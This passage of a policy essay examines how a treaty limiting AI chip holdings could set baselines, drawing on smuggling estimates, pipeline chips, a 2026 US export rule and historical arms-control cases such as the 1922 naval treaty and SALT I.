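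Uncertainty about unreported cases accounts for more of the ranges' width. Indictments and press reports describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that these cases cover between 10 and 80 percent of all diversion, and the evidence can't narrow that range much. Its estimate from diverted chips had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and a check based on chips on sale in China gave about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but the sales estimate uses CNAS's assumptions about how much each dealer sells, and ChinaTalk's figure also starts from CNAS's. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than if they were independent.

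Procurement and trade records alone reveal very little. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips at universities and research institutes. In three years of trade data, it found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. It says these figures almost certainly understate the true volume. Forecasts have also been too low. CNAS (2023) expected that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year into China, but it later estimated about 140,000 for 2024.

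Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal shipments that one of them did not record. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it is visible only because China recorded the imports. Selling the chips in these servers isn't illegal in China, so importers had little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. A treaty that limited China's holdings might give them a reason to do so.

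Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. On these figures, leaving smuggled chips out of a declaration would understate the world total by only about 3 percent but China's baseline by about a third.

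### Missiles, plutonium and nerve agents

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union declared 239 SS-23 missiles and destroyed them all, according to US inspectors cited by the Los Angeles Times (1990). But two years before signing, it had transferred another 72 to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The declaration therefore left out nearly a quarter of the 311 missiles.

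Inspections didn't reveal the gap. On 23 February 1990 the US government told Congress that the treaty was meeting its goal "under condition of strict verification". Within days, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1990), the East German press reported that the missiles were there. The Roanoke Times (1990) reported that Washington then questioned Moscow, and Soviet officials named the three countries that had received the missiles. The recent fall of communist governments in East Germany and Czechoslovakia probably helped the story get out.

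The Soviet Union said that the missiles belonged to its allies, which the treaty didn't bind. If so, its declaration was accurate, but the United States accused it of negotiating in bad faith. Bulgaria and Slovakia still had some of the missiles in 1997 and were resisting US pressure to destroy them. A rule requiring parties to declare transfers from the two years before the cutoff would barely have covered these missiles, if at all, so chip negotiators might want a longer period.

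Physical evidence contradicted North Korea's plutonium declaration. In May 1992 the country told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated several operations over about three years. US satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium the plant had produced.

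The agency asked to inspect those sites in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended its withdrawal in June. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was wrong, but they couldn't say by how much. US intelligence thought the missing plutonium might be enough for one or two bombs. A chip has no built-in clock of this kind, although an undeclared chip's serial number could show when it left the factory and who first bought it.

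Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, set up a team in 2014 to examine the declaration. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents and their ingredients in places where Syria hadn't declared any work with them. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times, often after inspectors confronted it with evidence. It also said it had used or converted about 2,000 bombs designed to carry chemical agents, but inspectors couldn't confirm this because no independent observer had watched.

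In April 2017, long after the declared stock had left the country, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. After eleven years of questioning President Assad's government, the OPCW still did not have a complete declaration. By late 2024 its team had raised 26 problems with the declaration and settled only seven. After Assad fell that December, the new government promised to cooperate, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the programme.

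### Amnesty for late corrections

An honest owner who finds a forgotten rack of chips should be able to report it without punishment. It is less clear whether amnesty would persuade anyone to declare chips they are hiding.

Suppose a company has a hidden chip worth $20,000 and expects a 25 percent chance that inspectors will find it, confiscate it and fine the company $20,000. Hiding the chip is then worth $10,000 on average (0.75 × $20,000 − 0.25 × $20,000). If an amnesty waives the fine for declaring late but the company must still give up the chip, the company would come forward only if the government paid it more than $10,000. If the chance of discovery rose to 50 percent, hiding the chip would be worth nothing on average, and almost any payment would be enough. Amnesty therefore works best when combined with a credible search and compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest several inducements,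 including buying chips, offering cheap electricity to owners who move them to monitored sites, and paying a lower price for broken chips to certify their destruction.

An amnesty should also have a deadline, because owners who expect another amnesty later can keep using hidden chips and wait. The first 90-day update of the register would be a natural deadline. Syria's amendments suggest that the amnesty should also cover only corrections that a party makes before inspectors ask about the chips involved.

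Smuggled chips would be the most awkward to cover. Their owners may be unable to show purchase records without exposing their suppliers to prosecution in the United States. The draft treaty would offer them little confidentiality, since Washington would see everything the technical body received. The inspectorate could instead record the chips and count them towards China's limit, but keep the suppliers' names confidential. Washington would probably object to any rule that also exempted the chips as legacy stock, because China would then have gained a larger permitted stock by smuggling.

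### When it pays to declare too many

A party gains by declaring chips it doesn't have if a larger baseline brings a larger allowance. Suppose the treaty requires A to reduce its holdings by a fixed percentage of what it declares. A really has 10 million H100-equivalents. It could hide 1 million, or it could invent an extra 1 million and later buy real chips up to its inflated allowance. If nobody noticed, it could end up with these totals, in millions:

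| Required cut | Honest declaration | Hides 1 million | Invents 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 20% | 8 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

A gains more by declaring chips that don't exist if the cut is small, and more by hiding chips if the cut is more than half. Invented chips are much easier for inspectors to detect. In the table, one in eleven of the H100-equivalents that A declares doesn't exist, so if the chips are all of one type, a random sample of 50 has a 99 percent chance of exposing the fraud. A small first cut would therefore be easier to verify than a large one. However, the table doesn't account for A's ability to use hidden chips for work that the treaty forbids, which makes hiding more attractive.

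If the treaty caps every country at 5 million chips and doesn't exempt old ones, a country has no reason to declare chips it doesn't have, because they would only increase the number it had to give up. If the treaty exempts particular old chips, a country does have a reason, because it could register a false serial number as a legacy chip and later put that number on a new one.

The easier way to inflate a baseline is to declare real chips that no longer work. Counting broken chips as working ones makes it harder to hide chips, but it would also let a state fill its declaration with scrap. Drafters could require states to list broken chips separately, and count those chips towards the limit but not the baseline. Inspectors would then have to switch on a sample of the chips as well as read their serial numbers.

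## Chips on order or under construction at the cutoff

Pipeline chips are chips that a party has ordered but not yet installed on the cutoff date. A party whose stock is growing fast has many of them. Suppose country A has 10 million H100-equivalents installed, another 3 million shipped but not installed, and 6 million more that its companies have ordered but that haven't shipped. A's baseline is then 10 million if the treaty counts only installed chips, 13 million if it also counts shipped chips, and 19 million if it counts all orders. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, counting shipped chips raises the baseline about as much as moving the cutoff date three months later, and counting all orders raises it about as much as moving the date eight months later.

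If the treaty caps A at 5 million chips but exempts those in its baseline, the exemption covers 15, 18 or 24 million, depending on which chips the baseline counts. If only installed chips are exempt, the other 9 million count as new. The cap allows 5 million of them, so A's companies have to cancel or give up 4 million, worth $68 billion to $100 billion at the prices used earlier. If shipped chips are also exempt, the excess falls to 1 million.

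Counting orders can also change the ratio between countries' baselines. If B has 1 million chips installed, 500,000 shipped and 2.5 million on order, A's baseline is ten times B's when only installed chips count, but less than five times when orders count too. A country that started buying recently will therefore want orders to count.

### Six places to draw the line

A factory takes several months to make processors, producing many at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Another plant then packages each processor, joining it to its memory and to the base that connects it to a server. The table splits A's pipeline further, again with invented numbers. Each line also admits the chips in the rows above it.

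| A chip counts once it is | A's baseline, in millions | Best proof | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 10 | Inspection, electricity records | Leaves out chips waiting for power |
| Delivered | 12 | Receipts and a stocktake | Buyers can fill warehouses |
| Shipped | 13 | Carrier and customs records | Sellers can rush shipments out |
| Packaged | 14 | Factory lists of serial numbers | The seller can still change the buyer |
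| On a wafer in production | 16 | Chip factory's records | The final owner may be undecided |
| Ordered | 19 | Contracts and payments | Orders are cheap to place and cancel |

Orders are the easiest to inflate. If an exemption is worth $20,000, as in the earlier example, and an order requires a $2,000 deposit, placing one is worthwhile whenever the chance of exemption is above 10 percent, even if the deposit is nonrefundable. A treaty that counted orders would have to require a large payment before the cutoff date and set a delivery deadline. Without the deadline, a company could keep an old contract open for years and use it to buy whatever chip was newest.

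Counting wafers would suit a limit on production better than a limit on holdings. A chip designer can start a batch before deciding who will get it, so two parties could both claim the same wafer. Nobody knows exactly how many working chips a wafer will yield until the factory has tested the chips. The factory may also be in a country outside the treaty, with no duty to open its records.

Governments already attach conditions to these early stages. A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allowed certain chip exports to China only if they didn't divert factory capacity from American customers. It also capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. A chipmaker needs production and shipment records to show it met those conditions, and treaty inspectors could ask for the same records.

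By the time a chip ships, it has a serial number and a named recipient, and a carrier that is usually independent of the buyer has recorded the journey. But a seller can load a plane the night before the deadline. The US chip import caps of January 2025, which the government never enforced, included an exception for goods in transit. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025), a shipment could go ahead under the old terms if it was aboard a carrier on its way to a port on 15 May and completed its journey by 14 June. Without the second date, a shipment could remain "in transit" indefinitely.

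A rule that counted only installed chips would penalise a buyer whose electricity connection is late. Counting delivered chips avoids this, but it lets a buyer with no data centre stockpile chips in a warehouse. Using the shipment date looks like the best compromise, provided the cutoff has already passed when buyers hear of it.

### Data centres with no chips in them

Some data centres will be finished but still empty on the cutoff date. Their owners will have paid for the buildings and may ask for an allowance equal to the number of chips they could hold.

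If A has 2 gigawatts of empty data centres, they would add about 2 million H100-equivalents to its baseline, at roughly 1,000 per megawatt. But A's companies have probably ordered chips to fill those buildings, so a treaty that counted both would count some capacity twice. The 2 million figure is also uncertain, because a more efficient chip gets more computing power from the same electricity supply. And empty data centres cost less than full ones, so buyers could use them to raise a baseline at low cost.

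A stock limit on chips should therefore give empty buildings no allowance. Their owners could still use them by moving in legacy chips from older sites, which would not raise A's total. Satellite images and electricity contracts would help inspectors keep a list of empty sites. Inspectors would want this list anyway, because an empty data centre is an obvious place to put undeclared chips.

### The battleship *Mutsu*

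Negotiators faced the same problem with half-built warships at the Washington conference of 1921–22. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened it on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap those under construction, along with many older ones. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in this because limits would shrink the American fleet as well as Japan's, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

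Hughes's list of ships to scrap included *Mutsu*, a Japanese battleship that he treated as unfinished. Japan answered that *Mutsu* was complete and had joined the fleet in late October, less than three weeks before the conference opened. Katō also pleaded that people in Japan felt strongly about the ship. In December, the Americans and British agreed that Japan could keep it if Japan scrapped an older ship instead and the ratio between the fleets stayed the same.

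The United States and Britain each wanted new ships in return. On 13 December, Hughes first suggested that the United States finish two battleships, *Colorado* and *Washington*. Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, protested that Britain had nothing comparable, according to the history site Navy General Board. In the end, the United States completed *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, and Britain was allowed to build two battleships it hadn't yet started. The table's tonnages come from the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

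| Country | New ships allowed | Older ships scrapped in return | Total before the swap | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Mutsu*, 33,800 tons | One battleship | Not listed | 301,320 tons |
| United States | Two, 65,200 tons | Two, 40,000 tons | 500,650 tons | 525,850 tons |
| Britain | Two, up to 70,000 tons | Four, 91,500 tons | 580,450 tons | 558,950 tons |

An exception for one ship of 33,800 tons thus led to other new battleships totaling up to 135,200 tons, four times its tonnage. The exception also raised each fleet's long-term limit by 5 percent. Hughes had proposed that the three fleets eventually settle at 500,000, 500,000 and 300,000 tons, and the treaty allowed 525,000, 525,000 and 315,000.

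Britain's total fell by 21,500 tons in the swap, but its fleet probably became stronger. The four ships it gave up dated from before the First World War, and the treaty let the new ones carry 16-inch guns, larger than any on the battleships Britain already had. Tonnage didn't reflect that improvement. Measuring a chip swap in H100-equivalents would better reflect differences in speed, but could still leave out improvements in memory.

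With chips, an exception could lead to a much larger increase, because the ratio between A and B is ten to one. Suppose B has a nearly finished cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the negotiators add it to B's baseline. If A insists on keeping the ratio, it gets another million, and the total rises by 1.1 million, eleven times the original exception. If A had the unfinished cluster instead, B would need only 10,000 more. Requiring B to retire 100,000 H100-equivalents of older chips would avoid the increase, so the treaty should make such a swap a condition of any exception.

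The 1922 naval treaty named every ship that each country could keep, so it didn't need to define when a ship was complete. Drafters of a chip treaty can't name millions of chips, but they could name the few dozen largest unfinished data centres and settle each case before signing. For replacement ships built later, the 1922 treaty required each country to report when it authorised the ship, laid the keel, and completed construction. Similar notices for large chip orders, sent at the time of order and again at shipment, would at least give the parties agreed dates to use in a dispute.

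### Battlecruisers that became aircraft carriers

The treaty also let each country convert up to two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap, including unfinished ones, into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, instead of the normal 27,000. The treaty gave economy as the reason, since the navies had already paid for the hulls. A history published by the U.S. Navy notes that the clause, perhaps unintentionally, encouraged countries to convert hulls instead of scrapping them.

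The United States converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* into aircraft carriers, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history. Japan had planned to convert *Akagi*'s sister ship *Amagi*, but the September 1923 earthquake wrecked its hull, so Japan used the battleship *Kaga* instead.

All four ships mattered in the Second World War. *Akagi* and *Kaga* were two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, and American aircraft sank both at the Battle of Midway in June 1942. *Lexington*'s aircraft helped sink a Japanese carrier in the Battle of the Coral Sea in May 1942, but *Lexington* was lost in the same battle. *Saratoga* survived the war. Before the war, the two American ships had given the US Navy more than a decade of practice with large carriers, including a 1929 exercise in which *Saratoga* launched a mock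 air raid on the Panama Canal.

None of this broke the treaty. It limited carriers to 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, and converted ships counted towards those totals. But the limits left plenty of room to build. The United States had no carrier in service when it signed, and the treaty described all existing carriers as experimental. The drafters had limited the ships they thought decisive more tightly than ships whose value nobody yet knew. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced by NavWeaps in *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, later restricted conversion by banning the addition of a landing deck to any capital ship that existed on 1 April that year.

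### Training clusters that switch to running models

An AI treaty might limit chips used to train models more tightly than chips used to run them. Suppose it allows each country 5 million H100-equivalents for training and 20 million for running models. Country A's companies have ordered 6 million for new training clusters, which is more than the training limit allows. They could declare that the chips will run models instead.

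This conversion would be far easier than the naval one. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* didn't enter service until late 1927, nearly six years after the treaty, and nobody could have turned them back into battlecruisers unnoticed. The same AI chip can often do both jobs, so its owner may only need to load different software and can reverse the change just as quickly. Inspectors could slow a reversal by asking A to remove the fast network links between groups of servers, which large training runs need, but A could buy the links again.

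Running models may also prove to be the more valuable use, as carriers did. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning consists of running the model, because the model learns from the results of attempting many tasks. A company can also use a running model to write training data for the next one, or to do AI research. A cluster that is actually used only to answer customers' questions isn't training a new model, though, and governments worried mainly about new models might accept the trade.

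The loophole disappears if the treaty limits holdings regardless of use, because A's 6 million chips then count the same whatever software they run. If drafters want separate limits, they could cap the number of conversions, which is the part of the 1922 clause that worked. The United States had six battlecruisers under construction and could convert only two.

### The US rule of November 2026

A recent American export rule had to deal with chips at several of these stages at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, made *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) public on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to any data centre worldwide that supplies a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.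 The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule also requires a licence for shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is based in the United States or has an American parent company.

It treated existing and pipeline chips as follows:

| Where the chips were on 19 November | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| On their way to the buyer | Qualifying shipments had 30 days to go ahead on the old terms |
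| Ordered but not shipped | A licence, if the buyer or the use fell under the new rule |
| Installed and already serving covered companies above the threshold | A licence within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027, to continue |
| Installed and serving other customers | No new licence unless that use changed |

The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms the 30-day and 90-day terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and describes the first as conditional. So physical goods got a grace period only if they had already shipped, as in January 2025, and chips that a buyer had paid for but were still in a factory did not qualify.

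The rule let installed chips stay where they were, but it didn't exempt the business some owners had bought them for. A data centre in Malaysia that rented its chips to a Chinese company could keep the chips but could lose the customer. If it continued renting to that company without a licence after 90 days, it would "face future export restrictions", which would affect its next purchase. That is probably the most practical threat available to a government that can't inspect the data centre.

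Owners could fairly say they had relied on the old rules. The US Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over a network fell outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre projects "contestable". A chip treaty that exempted legacy chips but restricted their use would provoke the same complaint, so it should state whether the exemption covers only possession or also existing use.

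The rule's exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers or social media users see, for example, resembles the carrier clause. A data centre can serve a Chinese company above the threshold without a licence if the chips run only these systems. There is no evidence yet that anyone has used the exception to hide training, but the bureau will have to distinguish recommender work from training remotely.

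### What happened to the stranded chips

Chinese companies had rushed to reserve computing power before the rule. Afterwards, chips meant for data centres serving them needed new buyers. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) cites three people who told CNBC that sellers were offering thousands of Nvidia B300s within a week. One of them, Jack Duhamel, who runs a marketplace for AI hardware, said the rule directly caused the surge in offers. Data centres in Asia were also trying to rent spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices dipped.

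Nvidia moved quickly and may have gone further than the rule required. It told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

Some sellers were looking to places where US rules forbade the chips altogether. In *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, Ferreira (2026) found B300 servers priced at up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. Amir (2026) reported in *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* that the reseller offered Russian buyers servers it said were in Malaysia. Nobody has shown that these were chips the rule had stranded, and China's grey market existed long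 before the rule. The quantities were also small. Even 10,000 B300s would be about 25,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of a percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

The incentive would be much larger under a treaty that left 4 million of A's chips without a lawful owner. Sellers would offer them to B, which would still have room under its cap, or to countries that hadn't signed. The 1922 negotiators anticipated this problem with warships and banned parties from giving or selling them to any foreign navy. They also banned a country at war from seizing ships it was building for another party. Both rules would be useful for chips. The second would help because a few places make most of the world's supply and could keep chips made for others if the treaty broke down.

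Removing chips costs least when nobody has made them yet. In the example, factories haven't started on 3 million of the 6 million chips that A has on order. If the treaty exempts only installed chips, A can cancel those 3 million and fit another 5 million under its cap, leaving 1 million for its government to buy and destroy for $17 billion to $25 billion. If the treaty also exempts shipped chips, A needs to cancel only 1 million orders and nobody has to destroy a working chip, but A ends up with 18 million H100-equivalents instead of 15 million. In either case, chipmakers would probably want compensation for the cancelled orders.

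## Freezing holdings at current levels

A freeze limits each party to what it holds on the cutoff date. In the example, country A could keep its 10 million H100-equivalents and country B its 1 million, but neither could add to its total. This appeals to negotiators because nobody has to give up a working chip and politicians can explain the rule to voters in a sentence. The governments also don't need to agree on a fair ratio between their holdings, since the treaty keeps the existing one.

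However, B would stay at a tenth of A's level for as long as the freeze lasted. A freeze must also specify what it counts, and countries can keep improving whatever it leaves out. If it counts chips, both countries can replace slow ones with fast ones. The United States and the Soviet Union had both problems with their 1972 freeze on missile launchers.

### The missile freeze of 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, along with a treaty limiting defences against missiles. The two agreements are known as SALT I. The freeze was to last five years, to give negotiators time to work out a more complete agreement, and the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes it as a "holding action".

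The *Interim Agreement* (1972), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, but let them finish launchers already under construction. It gives no totals for these launchers. Each country's limit was the number it had built or was building, and Washington relied on its own estimate of the Soviet figure. For submarines, a protocol set each country a baseline number of launchers and a higher ceiling. A country could exceed its baseline only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. The table adds the land-based totals that the Department of State (1972) reported to Nixon.

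| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land, including those under construction | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| On submarines, baseline | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | About 2,358 |
| On submarines, ceiling after trade-ins | 710 | 950 |

The SALT I freeze allowed the Soviet Union 38 percent more missile launchers than the United States. Each side could replace older launchers with submarine launchers, which changed the mix but not the total. The American ceiling on submarine launchers, for example, was the baseline plus the 54 older land-based launchers that the United States could retire.

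Washington accepted the lower total because the freeze didn't interfere with its plans. It didn't intend to build more land-based launchers, and its next submarine couldn't be ready before 1978. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, according to *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Henry Kissinger's office wrote for him when he was Nixon's national security adviser. The protocol limited the Soviet Union to 62. The forecast of 80 to 85 may have been too high. Earlier in 1972, Odeen and Sonnenfeldt had told Kissinger in *SALT and New SLBM Intelligence* that Soviet production was slowing while the shipyards modified the design. A freeze looks better to the side that is behind if it expects its rival to grow quickly, so that side has to judge whether the forecast is right.

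The two countries also agreed to observe the freeze from the day they signed it, about four months before it took effect on 3 October. Either could end this standstill by giving notice that it wouldn't ratify. A chip treaty could copy that clause, although it wouldn't help against a country that stalled without giving notice.

### The argument over Soviet submarines

A freeze at current levels requires agreement on what those levels are. On 17 May, nine days before the signing of SALT I, Kissinger (1972) passed on a text in which the Soviet Union claimed 48 modern missile submarines, finished or under construction. The United States estimated 41 to 43. If the Soviet Union started from 48, it could build several more submarines without retiring anything, and Kissinger thought the Senate would then reject the deal.

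The Americans proposed a baseline of 740 launchers instead of a number of submarines. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, explained that the figure came partly from a US estimate of current Soviet holdings, which was 608 to 652 launchers on modern submarines and another 100 on old ones, or 708 to 752 in all. The negotiators also worked backwards from the ceiling of 950, subtracting the 209 old land-based launchers they knew the Soviet Union could trade in, which gave 741. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message*, called 740 "a relatively safe arbitrary figure".

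On the day before the signing, Soviet officials first suggested 768 launchers, or 48 submarines with 16 each. They then accepted 740 but refused to count 70 launchers on old diesel submarines, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*. Kissinger agreed to leave those out, provided that any modern missile on a diesel submarine would count towards the limit of 950.

This made the baseline of 740 launchers more generous. The United States estimated that the Soviet Union had only 638 to 682 launchers on nuclear-powered submarines, finished or under construction, so it could add between 58 and 102 before it had to retire any. But if it had 48 modern submarines with 16 launchers each, it had 768 launchers and was already over the baseline.

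American mistakes had made the argument worse. Intelligence agencies had overestimated Soviet submarine building, and officials had repeated the inflated figures in press leaks and in the talks. US officials thought a freeze at signature would let the Soviet Union have 690 to 720 launchers on modern submarines. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt estimated the real figure at about 604, fewer than the American 656, and thought this might help explain why the Soviet Union didn't want to include submarines. They suggested letting the Soviet Union trade old land-based launchers for new submarine ones, and this became part of the deal. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the trade because it would give the two countries unequal totals.

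Governments that agreed to freeze chips at current levels could have the same argument. With the 5 percent error in the earlier example, A could plausibly claim anything from 9.5 million to 10.5 million H100-equivalents, a 1 million range that equals B's entire stock.

Allies could cause another dispute. The Soviet Union said it would have a right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more. The United States rejected the claim, and they signed the agreement with the disagreement unresolved. If A's allies were outside a chip freeze, B would probably ask for a similar right.

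### More warheads on the same launchers

The Interim Agreement counted launchers rather than warheads, which do the damage. By 1972 the United States was fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. The agreement allowed both countries to modernise and replace their missiles, and the Department of State told Nixon that the agreement didn't prohibit putting new Minuteman III missiles into existing silos or new Poseidon missiles into existing submarines.

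Kissinger's office expected the current programme to raise the number of warheads on Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without any new silos. Converting the remaining Minuteman missiles would add nearly 1,000 more. Each Poseidon could carry 10 warheads, so a submarine with 16 missiles could carry 160. The office also thought the submarine force could carry another 1,500 to 2,000 warheads if the navy accepted a shorter range.

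The agreement did contain some limits on quality. Neither country could convert a launcher for light missiles into one for modern heavy missiles, or increase the dimensions of its silos by more than 10 to 15 percent. This still allowed a silo's volume to grow by about 50 percent, if it was made 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper. The two sides also couldn't agree on what a heavy missile was, and the United States announced a definition that the Soviet Union had not accepted.

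Negotiators had also tried to limit multiple warheads. The United States wanted to restrict testing and deployment, which it thought it could monitor. The Soviet Union wanted to restrict production and deployment but refused the inspections that the United States considered necessary to check production. The talks failed, and the launcher freeze went ahead without limits on multiple warheads.

The Pentagon used the limit on numbers to argue for better weapons. In August 1972, a spokesman said that since the agreements ruled out superiority in numbers, "we are recommending technological superiority", according to a newspaper editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). The Soviet Union also modernised, deploying three new types of land-based missile over roughly the next ten years, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*.

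### Senator Jackson's demand for equal numbers

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who distrusted the agreement, thought America's lead in warheads would be temporary. The Soviet Union could develop multiple warheads of its own, but the freeze stopped the United States from catching up in launchers. If both countries put three warheads on each land-based missile, for example, the Soviet Union would have 4,854 and the United States 3,162.

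Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that didn't hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. In the long run, he told the Senate, "there is no substitute for equal numbers of launchers", allowing for differences in how much the missiles could carry. The Senate passed the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 11 September, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009). The request didn't bind the president, but it gave Jackson a standard for judging the next treaty.

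That treaty, SALT II, set equal ceilings in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. The treaty didn't satisfy Jackson, and other critics also said it failed his test, as a broadcast in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) shows. Equal launcher numbers didn't settle whether the two forces were equal, because Soviet land-based missiles were larger and the United States had more bombers.

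For chips, the episode suggests that an unequal freeze might be easier to accept the first time than to renew. B's legislature could approve it as a temporary measure and attach a demand for equality in the next treaty. A would then stand to lose a tenfold lead in the next negotiation, whereas the Soviet lead in launchers was only 38 percent.

### The campaign for a complete nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed freezing the quality of weapons as well as their number. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in 1980, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed to deliver them. She told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that she wanted a proposal that was "simple, effective and bilateral". Both countries could repair old missiles or replace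 them with others of the same type, but could not introduce better ones.

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982, and a poll the next month found that 74 percent of Americans favoured a verifiable freeze by both countries. That August, a freeze resolution lost in the House of Representatives by 204 votes to 202. In November, voters approved freeze proposals on 25 of 28 state and local ballots. The House passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. One amendment required the freeze to end if reductions didn't follow within a set time. The Senate set aside Kennedy's version that October, and the two countries never negotiated a complete freeze.

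President Reagan objected mainly that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would make permanent. His administration pointed to Soviet land-based missiles that threatened American ones, and to about 600 medium-range missiles that could strike US allies. A freeze would have stopped the American weapons meant to counter them. The campaign replied that the two forces were roughly equal overall. The Soviet Union had more and larger missiles, but the United States had more warheads and many more long-range bombers, and each country could destroy the other many times over.

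Both sides were using correct figures but counting different things. In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected a partial freeze proposed by the United States because it would have kept the Soviets in second place. By 1983 the Soviet Union was proposing a complete freeze at the United Nations, arguing that the two countries were now equal. A government's view of a freeze seems to depend heavily on whether it thinks it is behind.

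Reagan also argued that a freeze would make reductions less likely, because a Soviet Union that was content with the frozen levels and faced no new American weapons would have little reason to accept cuts. The freeze campaign answered that stopping the arms race would make serious talks on reductions possible. Later events gave Reagan's argument some support, because the United States deployed its medium-range missiles in Europe and the INF Treaty then eliminated such missiles on both sides. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, so the deployment may not have caused the change in Soviet policy.

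Finally, the administration said that nobody could verify a ban on production, especially for small weapons and for aircraft that could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs. Forsberg's supporters thought a complete ban would be easier to check than a quota, since any sign of production would be a violation. They added that each country had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, so a few secret ones would make little difference. Even some experts who had defended earlier arms treaties doubted that either government would accept the necessary inspections.

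### Replacing old chips one for one

Suppose A's 10 million H100-equivalents are 10 million actual H100s, and B has 1 million H100s. New chips are three times as fast, and each country replaces a quarter of its original stock every year. A freeze could treat the replacements in several ways, with these results after four years, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Rule | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
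| Freeze on the number of chips, with any model as a replacement | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Freeze on total capacity, with any model as a replacement | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Freeze on the number of chips, with only the same model as a replacement | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| No replacements, with 5 percent of chips failing each year | 8.1 | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| No freeze | 457 | 45.7 | 411 |

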